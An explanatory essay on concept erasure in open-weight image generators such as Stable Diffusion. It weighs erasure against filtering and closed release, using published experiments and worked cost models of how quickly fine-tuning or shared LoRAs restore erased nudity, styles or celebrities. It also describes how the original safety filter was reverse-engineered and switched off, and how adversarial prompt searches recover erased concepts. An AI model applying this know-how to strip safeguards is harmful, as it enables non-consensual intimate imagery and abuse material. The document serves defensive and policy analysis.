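# Is It Worth Releasing Open Image Models With Concepts Erased When Fine-Tuning Can Restore Them?

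## What concept erasure does and what a developer can do instead

A text-to-image model turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Stable Diffusion is the best-known one that people can run on their own machines. Stability AI published it in August 2022 as an open-weight release, which meant anyone could download the model's weights, run them and change them. Weights are the numbers that are set during training and determine what the model draws. Stable Diffusion was trained on pictures from the web, including pornography, and could generate pornography too.

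In concept erasure, a developer alters the weights of a finished model so that it stops producing a chosen kind of content, such as nudity or the style of a named painter, and tries to leave everything else unchanged. But people who download the weights can alter them too, and brief fine-tuning usually brings the erased content back. Whether erasure is still worth a developer's time depends on its drawbacks, whom it hinders, and what the developer could have done instead.

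### How a diffusion model draws

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, meaning it makes pictures by removing noise. To train one, developers add random noise to captioned images and have a neural network predict the noise from each noisy image and its caption. They adjust the network's weights to reduce its errors. After enough training, the network can start from pure noise and remove it in small steps, commonly 50, until a picture that fits the prompt remains.

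Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, divide the model into three parts. A text encoder converts the prompt into numbers. A network called the U-Net predicts the noise. An autoencoder lets the U-Net work on a compressed version of the image and expands the result to full size. The prompt reaches the U-Net through its cross-attention layers, and it matters whether an erasure method edits those layers or the others.

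One more piece of machinery matters, because erasure turns it round. At every step the U-Net predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without, and the software exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\theta}(x_t, t) + \alpha\,[\epsilon_{\theta}(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta}(x_t, t)]$$

Here $x_t$ is the partly denoised image at step $t$, $c$ is the prompt, $\epsilon_{\theta}$ is the noise that the U-Net predicts with weights $\theta$, and $\tilde{\epsilon}$ is the prediction that the software uses. The bracketed term represents the prompt's influence on the picture, and setting $\alpha$ above 1 makes the picture follow the prompt more closely.

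A checkpoint is a saved file of a model's trained weights. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, from the Munich research group behind the model, lists four checkpoints, v1-1 to v1-4. Most of the experiments below start from v1-4, which is v1-1 after two more rounds of training. In total, v1-4 was trained for about 1.17 million updates, each on a batch of 2,048 images. Training version 1 took 150,000 hours on A100 graphics cards, according to the model card.

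Fine-tuning trains an existing checkpoint further on a small set of examples, and it costs very little compared with training the original model. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* that three to ten pictures are enough to teach a model a particular person's appearance, and that an efficient run typically takes less than an hour on a small graphics card.

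The efficiency comes from LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the technique for language models, freezing the original weights and training small added matrices. Suppose one layer of the network is a table $W$ of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all million of them. LoRA leaves $W$ alone and trains two thin tables, $B$ (1,000 by 4, say) and $A$ (4 by 1,000), which contain 8,000 numbers in total. The layer then computes with $W + BA$. The two tables can be shared as a small add-on file, so thousands of people can download and apply the result of one person's hour of training.

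### Erased Stable Diffusion

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method that much later work builds on or tries to break. ESD needs only the name of the unwanted content, not pictures of it, because the model can already draw that content and its own predictions can be used to train it.

The procedure uses two copies of the checkpoint. One stays frozen, with weights $\theta^*$. The other, with weights $\theta$, is the copy to edit. The developer has the editable copy partly draw a picture for the unwanted concept $c$, then runs the frozen copy on that half-finished picture twice, with and without $c$. Call the frozen copy's prediction with the concept $n_c$ and its prediction without it $n_0$. Together they give a target, and training pushes the editable copy's own prediction towards it:

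$$\epsilon_{\theta}(x_t, c, t) \leftarrow n_0 - \eta\,[n_c - n_0]$$

The left side is what the edited model predicts when the prompt contains the concept. The first term on the right is what the original model predicts with no prompt. The bracket is, as before, the pull of the concept on the picture, and $\eta$ sets how strongly the edit counters it. Ordinary guidance adds that pull, whereas ESD subtracts it, so after training the word "nudity" steers the edited model away from nudity. The edit takes 1,000 updates, each on one sample.

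Which weights to edit depends on the concept. The ESD-x variant changes only the cross-attention layers, so it suppresses a concept mainly when the prompt names it. Gandikota and colleagues recommend it for an artist's style because a broader edit also damaged other artists' styles. ESD-u changes the other layers of the U-Net and suppresses the concept whether or not the prompt names it. This suits nudity, which often appears in images when users didn't request it.

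The test of ESD-u used 4,703 prompts from a public benchmark designed to elicit offensive pictures, and an automatic detector, NudeNet, counted exposed body parts. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 images with exposed body parts. The erased version produced 134, a drop of 83%, and its image quality on ordinary prompts barely changed. Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered explicit images out of the training data, produced 417. Many of the benchmark's prompts contain no sexual words, though, so these counts are better evidence of how erasure affects users who come across nudity by accident than of how it affects users who are looking for it.

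In a small test of style erasure, thirteen people rated, from 1 to 5, how likely it was that a picture came from the same artist as five genuine works. Imitations by the original model scored 3.21 and those by the erased model 1.12. Genuine works by the artist scored only 3.85, which suggests that style is hard to measure. Whole classes of object were harder to erase. Across ten classes, an image classifier recognised the erased object in 12.6% of pictures, down from 78.2%, but recognition of the other nine classes also fell, to 63.2%. Erasing churches mostly failed because the model dropped the crosses but kept the buildings.

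In 2023 Gandikota and colleagues, who invented the method, believed that erasure would hold against people who had the weights. They wrote in their abstract that it works permanently, "so it cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights", and kept the sentence in the version published that October. In the body of the paper they were a little more careful, writing that users cannot "easily" circumvent it, but they still concluded that erasure makes the weights safe to distribute. The claim was fair when comparing erasure with the alternatives they had in mind, filters and steering tricks, because a user can remove those by editing a few lines of code but cannot remove erasure that way. But they tested nudity, styles and objects only by prompting the edited model and examining its output, which cannot show what happens when somebody trains the model again.

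Two of the same researchers have since helped qualify the claim, even for users who don't change the weights. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish methods that destroy a model's ability to draw something from methods that only guide the model to avoid drawing it. They took models with ten objects and three art styles erased and searched automatically for inputs that would bring the concept out. With plain prompts, a classifier found the erased concept in 3.6% of the pictures from ESD-x and 1.0% of those from ESD-u. With the best inputs the search found, the figures were 65.9% and 31.8%. A cruder method, which trains the model directly to do worse on the concept, stayed at 0.6% under the same search, but it reduced recognition of unrelated concepts to 52.2%, against 70.4% for ESD-u. So the methods that do less damage to other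 concepts seem to leave most of the erased concept in place.

Kim and Qi catalogue about two dozen other methods, including some that calculate the new weights directly, without a training loop, and some that intervene only while the model generates an image. Those that intervene during generation leave the checkpoint unchanged, so in an open-weight release they protect about as well as a filter does.

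### What else a developer can do

Erasure competes with four other choices, and the main difference between them is who can reverse them.

| Option | When it acts | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Release the model unchanged | Never | There is nothing to undo |
| Add a safety filter | After the model has drawn a picture | Anyone who runs the code, with no training |
| Erase the concept | After training, before release | Anyone who fine-tunes the checkpoint or applies someone else's LoRA |
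| Filter the training data | Before training | Anyone who fine-tunes the content in |
| Keep the weights closed | At every request | The developer; users can only hunt for prompts that slip through |

The first Stable Diffusion came with a safety filter, a separate program that checks each finished picture. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out from the code how it operates. The filter converts the picture into a list of numbers, compares it with 17 stored lists that each represent a forbidden concept, and blacks out the picture if it is too close to any of them. Stability AI had not documented the 17 concepts. Rando and colleagues recovered 15 exactly and the other two nearly exactly. All 17 concerned sex or nudity, so the filter did not block violence or gore. It became stricter when a picture resembled any of three further concepts,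 all depictions of children.

The filter's quality hardly mattered for people who ran the model themselves, since they could switch the filter off. A tutorial published in the month of release advertised a five-second method in its title. Such a filter is still useful to a company that builds a website on top of the model and wants to restrict what its users can generate, but it can't stop a user who controls the software. Rando and colleagues thought developers would do better to clean the training data.

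OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company used classifiers to remove violent and sexual images from the data before training its April 2022 image generator. OpenAI set the classifiers to remove too much rather than too little, reasoning that it could always teach a model more later, whereas making it forget is much harder. The classifiers removed about 5% of the data, most of it harmless. Filtering also skewed the rest. Captions containing "woman" became 14% less frequent, compared with 6% for "man", and in an experiment with an earlier model, filtering led the prompt "a ceo" to produce almost only men. OpenAI then gave some of the remaining images more weight to correct for this.

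That reasoning about teaching and forgetting favours a company that keeps its weights, but it works against one that publishes them, because strangers can also teach the model more later, even if it was never trained on the content. Filtering also has to happen before training. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* announced a model trained on data without adult images, but a developer who discovers a problem in a finished model can filter the data only by paying to train again. Erasure is attractive largely because it avoids that expense.

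Closed deployment means offering the model only as a hosted service, so users send prompts and receive images but never get the weights. The developer can then check every request, suspend accounts and fix a weakness the day it is discovered, but can do none of this once other people have downloaded the weights. The protection is weaker if the company sells fine-tuning as a service, which Creţu and colleagues note OpenAI does for one of its closed models. A developer can also start with closed deployment, watch what users try, and release the weights later.

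Developers combine these measures. DALL·E 2 was not released openly, and it had filters on its training data, prompts and generated images. Among companies that publish weights, Black Forest Labs (2026), which makes the FLUX image models, describes filtering known child abuse images out of the training data, fine-tuning in several rounds to suppress certain concepts, forbidding unlawful use in the licence, and providing filters for whoever hosts the model. Some researchers want to add immunization, altering the checkpoint before release so that harmful fine-tuning works badly.

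### What developers want gone, and why the evidence is mostly about nudity

Two of the harms are grave: non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and child sexual abuse material (CSAM). NCII means sexual images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. Creţu and colleagues follow US law in defining CSAM as any visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving someone under 18. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the AI-generated NCII and CSAM to a few open-weight models trained on pornographic web data. It cites the US clearing house for reports of child exploitation, which received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024, though that count includes things other than images.

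Imitating artists' styles raises a different complaint, about livelihoods and copyright, and a group of artists sued Stability AI over it in January 2023. Pictures of real people are a concern even when the people are clothed, and the original safety filter did not restrict them.

Developers target nudity because it can be part of illegal or harmful images, although nudity itself is not a crime and is usually harmless. A model can combine concepts that appear only separately in its training data, so one trained on images of clothed children and on adult pornography may be able to produce CSAM even if that data contains none. Removing either concept should make the combination harder, but a model that cannot draw children, or people at all, is much less useful than one that cannot draw nudes.

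Researchers cannot lawfully or decently generate CSAM to test a safeguard, and testing for NCII requires a victim, so they measure substitutes. Creţu and colleagues measured how easily a model could produce a child wearing glasses, as a harmless stand-in for a forbidden combination. Most others count nude images, for which a standard set of prompts and a free detector already exist. Outside the laboratory, Kamachee and colleagues similarly assume that a model's popularity for sexual content in general indicates its popularity for NCII. This is plausible because both require the same or nearly the same abilities. But a count of nude images includes lawful pictures of invented adults as well as pictures that hurt someone, so a safeguard could greatly reduce the total while mostly inconveniencing people who were doing no harm.

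## The case against erasure, the case for it, and how to weigh them

Both sides accept that a determined person with the weights can undo erasure through further training, known as relearning. They disagree about how much that matters to everyone else, and about what a developer would have done if erasure weren't an option.

### The case against

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) start from the view that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard. They think developers can at most hope to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous", and are not sure that even this is possible. Much of their evidence comes from language models, where researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands of fine-tuning examples or more. When other teams attack such defences, the best last several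 hundred steps. Even thousands of steps might not be much of an obstacle, since running them may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Only one person has to restore the erased concept. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts the people who might misuse an open model into four tiers. Ordinary users don't modify the weights and rely on tricks that others have published. Skilled developers can train a LoRA on a single machine. Above them are professional teams, and then organisations with resources like the original developer's. An open-weight release reaches all four tiers at once, and ordinary users don't need any skill if somebody more capable removes the safeguard and uploads the result.

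Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for the largest general-purpose models, which take powerful hardware to fine-tune, so they expect misuse of those models to be concentrated among well-resourced groups. Image generators are much easier to fine-tune, and one hobbyist with a graphics card can do it. If the hobbyist shares the file, it hardly matters that 99% of users could not have made it themselves. Kamachee and colleagues found thousands of derivatives for sexual content on Civitai, a popular site for sharing models.

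Even if nobody restores the erased content, users can still turn to an older model that never had anything erased. Turning to another model or tool is called substitution, and a single developer can do little about it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) concluded that people will keep misusing the image models already released, however well developers protect later ones. Erasure can also damage concepts the developer meant to keep. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) cites work in which erasing "garbage truck" also made a model worse at generating tow trucks. Erasing a concept might therefore make the model worse for all its users while doing almost nothing to limit access to the content.

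The remaining objection is that erasure can mislead the developer. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* says that erasing a concept that can re-emerge gives "a false sense of safety". *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), by a large group of computer scientists and legal scholars, distinguishes between removing information from a model and suppressing it in the model's output. The false sense of safety is easy to acquire because most "unlearning" methods for generative models only suppress information, and researchers usually check them just by prompting, which can't reveal the difference. A manager or regulator who hears that a company has "erased" nudity may imagine that it was deleted like a row from a database. Casper and colleagues add that as long as nobody routinely tests open models by tampering with them, developers have an incentive to pass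 evaluations with superficial safeguards.

False confidence is the most serious of these objections because it means erasure could increase harm. A company that trusts the erasure might publish a model when it would otherwise have kept the weights closed or retrained on cleaner data, and nobody can recall published weights.

### The case for

Defenders of erasure focus on less determined users. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards from an open model, though highly motivated ones remain a concern. The experts also say that taking a model down from a hosting site creates a significant barrier for many casual wrongdoers, but motivated people can still find a copy.

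Casual users run a model as released and give up if they can't easily get the erased content, while committed users will spend time, money or skill to get it. Most of the case for erasure depends on there being many casual users, and on some of them doing real damage.

Kamachee and colleagues think that some do. They write that a substantial fraction of the people who make NCII are teenagers, and that many are minors with little technical skill. An obstacle that is trivial for a programmer may be enough to stop a fifteen-year-old who wants a picture of a classmate and loses interest after ten minutes. Kamachee and colleagues concede that clever prompts or brief fine-tuning can partly defeat most current methods, but they still count these methods as a barrier. Stephen Casper co-wrote both this paper and the more doubtful one on open technical problems. The two positions are compatible, since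 a barrier can be worth having against teenagers even if it would not stop a professional.

Erasure also reduces accidents, even if attackers can undo it, because someone who restores nudity in their own copy of a model doesn't restore it in anyone else's. The 83% drop that Gandikota and colleagues measured is a benefit of this kind, since the prompts often contained no sexual words. The availability of other models doesn't reduce this benefit either, because people who never wanted a nude picture won't go to another model to get one. The benefit is less secure for a business that fine-tunes the erased model for some innocent purpose. Tse and colleagues cite evidence from language models that harmless training data can accidentally weaken safety training, so such a business should test the model again afterwards.

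There is also a legal argument for erasure. If a model can produce sexual images of real people without modification, a user who makes them can plausibly say they were only playing with it. That is harder to claim if the developer has erased the ability and the user had to install or train something to restore it. Kamachee and colleagues list this among the benefits of safeguards, since lawmakers can then target deliberate circumvention. Developers may also have their own legal reasons to erase concepts. An Arkansas law of April 2025 lets the state's attorney general sue the provider or developer of an image generator that somebody used to make deepfakes, if the company lacked "reasonable safeguards". It is unclear whether a court would apply that phrase to an erasure that takes under an hour to undo.

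### Is the cat out of the bag?

Kamachee and colleagues use the term "cat-out-of-the-bag" for the argument that one company's precautions are pointless once another has released a model without any. They were writing about video generators, where several capable open models were already available, but the argument applies equally to images.

Their main reply is a comparison with online piracy. Pirated films never became impossible to find, yet measures that made them harder to find had measurable effects. They cite one review by Smith, which concluded that removing links to pirated content from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%. They also argue that early releases set habits. LAION, a non-profit, published a huge set of web images in March 2022. A researcher reported CSAM in it in December 2023, and LAION put out a cleaned version in August 2024. By then developers had already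 used the original to train models that people still use, including versions of Stable Diffusion.

The piracy comparison only partly supports erasure. Search engines that hide pirate sites affect a whole market, and frustrated viewers can buy the film instead. A developer who erases nudity affects only one model, whose users' nearest alternative is another free model. The comparison is therefore a better argument for sites like Civitai removing abusive add-ons than for a developer erasing a concept. The LAION story also gives erasure only limited support, because it is mainly about what goes into training.

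Their point about incentives is stronger. If every developer decides that its rivals have made precautions pointless, nobody takes precautions, and the pessimists turn out to be right. Kamachee and colleagues call the cat-out-of-the-bag argument a pretext for a race to the bottom. Taking precautions now wouldn't remove the models already released, but people who want realistic pictures will have less reason to use them as newer models improve.

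None of this helps much with CSAM. Creţu and colleagues point out that people who seek it already break the law and use sophisticated tools to obtain it, and are likely to cooperate to bring costs down. They warn that small barriers may not deter such people. These offenders may also be in no hurry. The same erasure could therefore be worth having against a teenager making NCII but close to useless against a committed CSAM offender.

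### Compared with what?

Much of this disagreement is about baselines. Kapoor and colleagues proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, the risk to society that an open model adds beyond what closed models or older technology already made possible. They applied their six-step framework to digitally altered NCII.

| Step | Answer for altered intimate images |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Individuals, or groups on sites such as Reddit and Telegram, who sexualise pictures of acquaintances and public figures |
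| Existing risk without open models | Photoshop and face-swapping tools; users of one Telegram bot made over 100,000 sexualised images of women |
| Existing defences | Removal by social media sites, with a non-profit coordinating some of it |
| Evidence of marginal risk | Fine-tuning can target a specific person, and once somebody shares the result, non-experts can use it easily |
| Ease of defending | Containing general image models is mostly infeasible, since many run on a phone or laptop; cracking down on models tailored for abuse is feasible |
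| Uncertainties and assumptions | Misuse of released models will continue, and can move to smaller or encrypted platforms |

They concluded that open models posed a considerable marginal risk for NCII. They also applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse, each on a different danger, and found that six had left steps incomplete.

Kapoor and colleagues compared open models as a class with a world without them. A developer with one more model to publish faces a different comparison, because open models already exist. Tse and colleagues write that a model that offers only what is already cheap and available elsewhere adds minimal risk, and they reserve the most intensive testing for releases that go beyond the best closed models. By the same reasoning, erasure should matter most for a model that draws people better than any model already available to download, and least for one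 that draws them worse than those models do.

Judging releases one at a time can miss their combined effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk can add up to a large one even if each looked acceptable. For example, ten developers could each publish a model slightly better at generating realistic nudes than the last, and each could correctly say that its own contribution was minor.

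Kapoor and colleagues also admit that a developer can't make a decision from the framework alone. It provides no way to weigh the benefits of openness against the risks, and it leaves out the downsides of not releasing. They think addressing NCII requires model developers to work with social media and model-sharing sites, which the framework can't make them do.

### Whether the original is already public

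For erasure, the most important part of the baseline is often the developer's own earlier release. If a company publishes a model and later releases a copy with nudity erased, anyone who wants nudity can download the original instead of retraining the erased copy. Tse and colleagues describe open release as one-directional, since a company can open a closed model later but can't close an open one. The company could ask hosting sites to take the old files down, which might put off casual users, but existing copies would remain. The erased copy therefore adds almost no obstacle to misuse, though it still reduces accidents and is useful to people who choose it, such as a school or a company building a public website.

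Erasure is a bigger obstacle when the company does it before anyone outside has the weights and publishes only the erased version. With no original to download, anyone who wants both this model's quality and the erased content has to fine-tune the model to restore it, or wait for somebody else to. The obstacle may not last long, because it shrinks once somebody posts a good restored version. It also depends on the company keeping the original secure, since a leak would make the original available again.

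The many experiments that start from Stable Diffusion 1.4 are good tests of the methods, but the original model was already public, so an erased copy could not have kept nudity from anyone who wanted it. The relearning times these experiments report are relevant to a real release only if the developer withholds the original.

A company may also have an old unerased model in circulation and a new one published only in erased form. People can then use the old model as a substitute, but the more image quality has improved between the two, the worse a substitute it is.

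### How long the obstacle takes to get over

Creţu and colleagues provide a way to express difficulty as time. They define it for somebody trying to get a forbidden image out of a model:

$$\text{total time} = t_1 + t_2 \times Q_{\alpha}$$

Here $t_1$ is the time it takes to adapt the model, which is zero for someone who only writes prompts. The time to generate and check one image is $t_2$, and $Q_{\alpha}$ is the number of tries needed to succeed with probability at least $\alpha$. If each try works with probability $r$, then all of $n$ independent tries fail with probability $(1-r)^n$, so $Q_{\alpha}$ is the smallest $n$ for which

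$$1-(1-r)^n \geq \alpha$$

Creţu and colleagues set $\alpha$ at 0.95. A developer would choose a very long time, such as 20 years, and check whether the total exceeds it. The aim is to make $Q_{\alpha}$ enormous for closed weights and $t_1$ enormous for open weights, so that adapting an open model takes about as much effort as training one from scratch. Existing methods can adapt a model in less than an hour, so developers are far from that goal.

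Suppose an erased model takes 5 seconds per image and gives the user what they want in 2% of tries. Relearning takes 16 minutes and raises the success rate to 50%. These numbers are illustrative, although one fine-tuning run did take Creţu and colleagues 16 minutes on a single graphics card.

For a single image, repeatedly prompting the erased model is quicker than relearning the concept. To be 95% sure of getting the image, a user needs 149 tries with the erased model, which take about 12 and a half minutes. After relearning, 5 tries are enough, but the total time, including the relearning, is almost 16 and a half minutes.

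The comparison changes for someone who wants more. On average, a success takes $1/r$ tries. That is 50 tries, or 250 seconds, with the erased model, and 2 tries, or 10 seconds, after relearning. For $k$ images the two routes take equally long when

$$250k = 960 + 10k$$

which gives $k = 4$. So relearning pays from about four wanted images. The table gives average times, and its last column assumes that somebody else has already done the relearning and shared a LoRA that takes one minute to download.

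| Images wanted | Keep prompting the erased model | Relearn first | Download a LoRA first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 min 10 s | 16 min 10 s | 1 min 10 s |
| 4 | 16 min 40 s | 16 min 40 s | 1 min 40 s |
| 20 | 1 h 23 min 20 s | 19 min 20 s | 4 min 20 s |

The shared LoRA cuts $t_1$ to the time it takes to download the file, and it is the fastest route even for one image. If 1,000 people download it, the 16 minutes its maker spent average about one second per person, which illustrates the first argument against erasure.

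The formula leaves out most of what might put off a casual user, such as finding out that relearning is possible, following instructions, owning a suitable computer or worrying about getting caught. Casper and colleagues think it is unclear whether having to collect training examples slows anyone down. The success rate, $r$, also depends on what the user will accept. Creţu and colleagues allow for users who insist on a realistic picture or a particular person's face, and $r$ could be far lower for them than for users who would accept any nude. But no model starts out able to depict a private individual's face, so a user who wants NCII of one often has to adapt the model anyway, and erasure adds to that work.

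### How many people it stops

Time is only a means to an end, which is fewer people getting the content. A simple sum brings the two cases together. For each group of users $g$, let $N_g$ be its size, $d_g$ the share whom erasure deters from getting the content out of this model, and $s_g$ the share of those deterred who then get it from another one. Then

$$\text{people stopped} = \sum_g N_g \times d_g \times (1-s_g)$$

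In this example, where all the numbers are invented, 1,000 people want the content, of whom 800 are casual users and 200 are committed. Erasure deters half of the casual users, but 70% of those find a substitute, so it stops 800 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 120 people. It deters 5% of the committed users, but 90% of those find a substitute, so it stops 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1 person. In total, it stops 121 of the 1,000.

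If casual substitution rises from 70% to 95% because a good unerased model is easy to find, the same work by the developer stops only 20 casual users and the same 1 committed user, or 21 in all. Most of the difference depends on what other companies release. This makes a race to the bottom a real danger, because a developer that considers only its own release may reasonably decide that stopping 21 users isn't worth the effort, even though erasure could stop 121 if other companies were careful too.

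The two groups also affect each other. If substitution is again 70%, but one committed user shares a LoRA so convenient that erasure deters only 10% of casual users, the total stopped falls from 121 to 25. Immunization would therefore be valuable mainly for its effect on casual users. Even if it kept every committed user from restoring the concept, 90% of them would go elsewhere, so it would stop only 20. But they would have no working LoRA to share, which would preserve the much larger number stopped among the 800 casual users.

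So far the comparison has been with releasing the model unchanged. If the developer had never published it, all 1,000 people would have had to look elsewhere, and at the original substitution rates 240 casual and 20 committed users would have failed to get the content. That is 260 people, compared with 121 under the erased release. If confidence in erasure persuaded the developer to publish, the decision let 139 more people get the content. This calculation leaves out the model's benefits to everyone else, so whether they justify that increase is a separate judgement.

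The sum also counts people, who may do very different amounts of harm. Suppose each casual user would have made 2 images and each committed user 200. Erasure still stops 12% of the people, but it prevents only 440 of 41,600 images, about 1%. Counting images may not be right either, since two pictures of a classmate passed around a school can do more harm than two hundred pictures of no identifiable person. Neither count includes people who get nudity without asking for it, whom erasure helps most reliably.

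## Laboratory experiments on how fast erased content returns

The original tests of the Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) method involved only prompting the edited model. Later researchers trained the edited model again and measured how much of the erased content came back. A few hundred training steps (updates to the weights) on one graphics card usually restored most of it, sometimes even when the training pictures didn't contain it.

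### Deliberate relearning

The clearest measurements come from Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*. They erased ten kinds of object, such as churches and French horns, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD and, separately, with Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which calculates new cross-attention weights directly instead of training them. They then fine-tuned the erased models for 500 steps with DreamBooth, a common technique for teaching a model a particular subject from a few pictures, or for about 200 steps with a method of their own. They used an image classifier to measure how often the models' pictures showed the object.

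| Erasure method | Original model | After erasure | After about 200 steps of their own method | After 500 steps of DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

On average, about 200 steps undid ESD completely. On an RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card, the DreamBooth runs averaged 245 seconds and the other runs averaged 369. Liu and Zhang timed runs for only one object, the cassette player, which even the original model rarely drew recognisably. The choice of object shouldn't affect the times much, because running time depends mainly on the number of steps.

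The averages include some failures. After UCE, the classifier still recognised golf balls in 68.5% of pictures, so there was little to restore, and DreamBooth then lowered the figure to 15%. Tench, a fish, reached only 4.5% with one method and 29.5% with the other, compared with 68% in the original model. Liu and Zhang weren't trying to maximise recovery, though, and someone who wanted to restore a particular concept could adjust the training and try again.

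They also tested five painters' styles. A score for how well the pictures matched a description of the style fell from 0.219 in the original model to 0.093 after ESD, then returned to 0.217 after about 200 steps. DreamBooth raised it to 0.666, which is so far above the original model's score that it casts some doubt on the measure.

Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, restored a style even faster. They took Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Van Gogh's style erased by ESD and fine-tuned it on 20 pictures, using one graphics card. By step 100, the model could generate a cat in that style, although the training pictures included no cats. They concluded that, for an attacker, fine-tuning the erased model was "essentially equivalent" to fine-tuning the ordinary one.

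Sexual content has returned after the fewest fine-tuning steps. In *PATRONUS* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025), erased models were fine-tuned on 200 captioned explicit pictures. ESD failed after one or two iterations, and SafeGen, another method for suppressing sexual content, failed within about ten. The exact numbers deserve some caution because the paper promotes a rival defence and the test scored how well pictures matched sexual prompts instead of counting nude ones. But *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work with a figure of the same order of magnitude, in which as few as 20 steps on harmful pictures largely restored the ability to generate them. *Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2024) had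 already warned that malicious fine-tuning could defeat both erasure and data cleaning.

The problem also occurs in FLUX.1-dev, a newer model with a different design. In *Concept Score Relearning*, Tae, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raised average explicit output across six erased versions of the model from 7.6% to about 50%, with the unerased original available as a reference.

### Return after harmless fine-tuning

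Fine-tuning can also restore erased content by accident. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned it for 1,000 steps, mostly with LoRA, on 250 generated portraits of ten other celebrities. With ESD, a recognition program identified the erased celebrities in 14.4% of pictures before the fine-tuning and 95.0% after it. With MACE, which combines calculated edits with LoRA training, the figure rose from 4.2% to 39.1%. With UCE, it rose only from 0.1% to 0.4%, even though the researchers trained all the weights, which is a harder test.

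The researchers tested seven erasure methods on four kinds of content, and the results varied a lot. In models erased with ESD, cars, ships and birds rose from 19.2% to 99.0%. Iron Man, the only character tested, rose from 0% to 10.0% with ESD and to 36.7% with the worst-performing method. "Unsafe" pictures, a category that covered hate, self-harm, violence and harassment but not nudity, rose from 54.7% to 84.0% with ESD, which had left many such pictures in the first place. Results for Stable Diffusion 2.1 were similar, except that Iron Man didn't return after erasure with ESD.

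The harmless pictures in these tests were fairly similar to the erased ones. Fine-tuning on portraits of celebrities brought back other celebrities who had been erased, and fine-tuning on pictures of objects brought back other erased objects. A company that fine-tunes a model on photographs of its furniture might see much less erased content return.

To test whether erased nudity returns, Li, Gu and colleagues fine-tuned several erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 200 steps on harmless pictures from one of two public collections, DreamBench++ and DiffusionDB, which both include people and artistic styles. The table gives the share of pictures in which a detector found sexual content when the models were given the sexual prompts from a standard benchmark. AdvUnlearn is an erasure method designed to withstand adversarial prompts, and ResAlign is the researchers' own erasure method.

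| Version | Before fine-tuning | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unerased | 36.0% | | |
| ESD | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.1% |
| SafeGen | 12.0% | 31.5% | 33.4% |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8% | 10.4% | 29.8% |
| ResAlign | 0.1% | 1.9% | 6.9% |

These results are bad for erasure, but not as bad as the celebrity results. ESD kept about two-thirds of its original reduction after fine-tuning on one collection and about half after the other, so it would still spare users of a fine-tuned model some unwanted nudity. But a model's score before fine-tuning does not reliably predict its score afterwards. AdvUnlearn scored much better than ESD before fine-tuning but worse after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB.

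Erased content mostly returns in response to prompts that ask for it. Suriyakumar and colleagues also tested 2,000 prompts for other things, and erased objects appeared for fewer than 1% of them. The practical risk is probably small for someone who fine-tunes a model to draw furniture and only requests furniture. It is larger for a business that lets the public type prompts.

Developers who keep their weights closed but sell fine-tuning have the same problem. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) describes how harmless training by a customer can weaken the suppression even when the company controls the process. It proposes storing the suppression in a separate LoRA, removing that LoRA during fine-tuning and reattaching it afterwards. This suits a company that reattaches the LoRA itself. In an open-weight release it would help only cooperative users, since anyone could leave the LoRA off.

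Researchers are still working on how to keep erased concepts from returning. *SPQR* (2025) benchmarks how safe models remain after harmless fine-tuning. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) adds a step after erasure that is meant to block the weight changes most likely to revive the concept. In its main example, training on unrelated pictures brought back Van Gogh's style only when that step was skipped.

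### Why the content comes back so quickly

The usual explanation is that erasure weakens the link between a prompt and the content but leaves most of the model's ability to draw it. In Liu and Zhang's formal account, an erasure method makes the model avoid certain pictures for a limited set of prompts at one exact setting of the weights, with no guarantee for other prompts or slightly different weights. ESD, which trains against the concept's name, fits this description well.

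Fast recovery alone doesn't prove that a concept survived erasure. Stable Diffusion can learn a stranger's face from a handful of pictures, so it might simply be learning the erased concept anew. Li, Gu and colleagues similarly say that an attacker can treat recovery as a new learning task.

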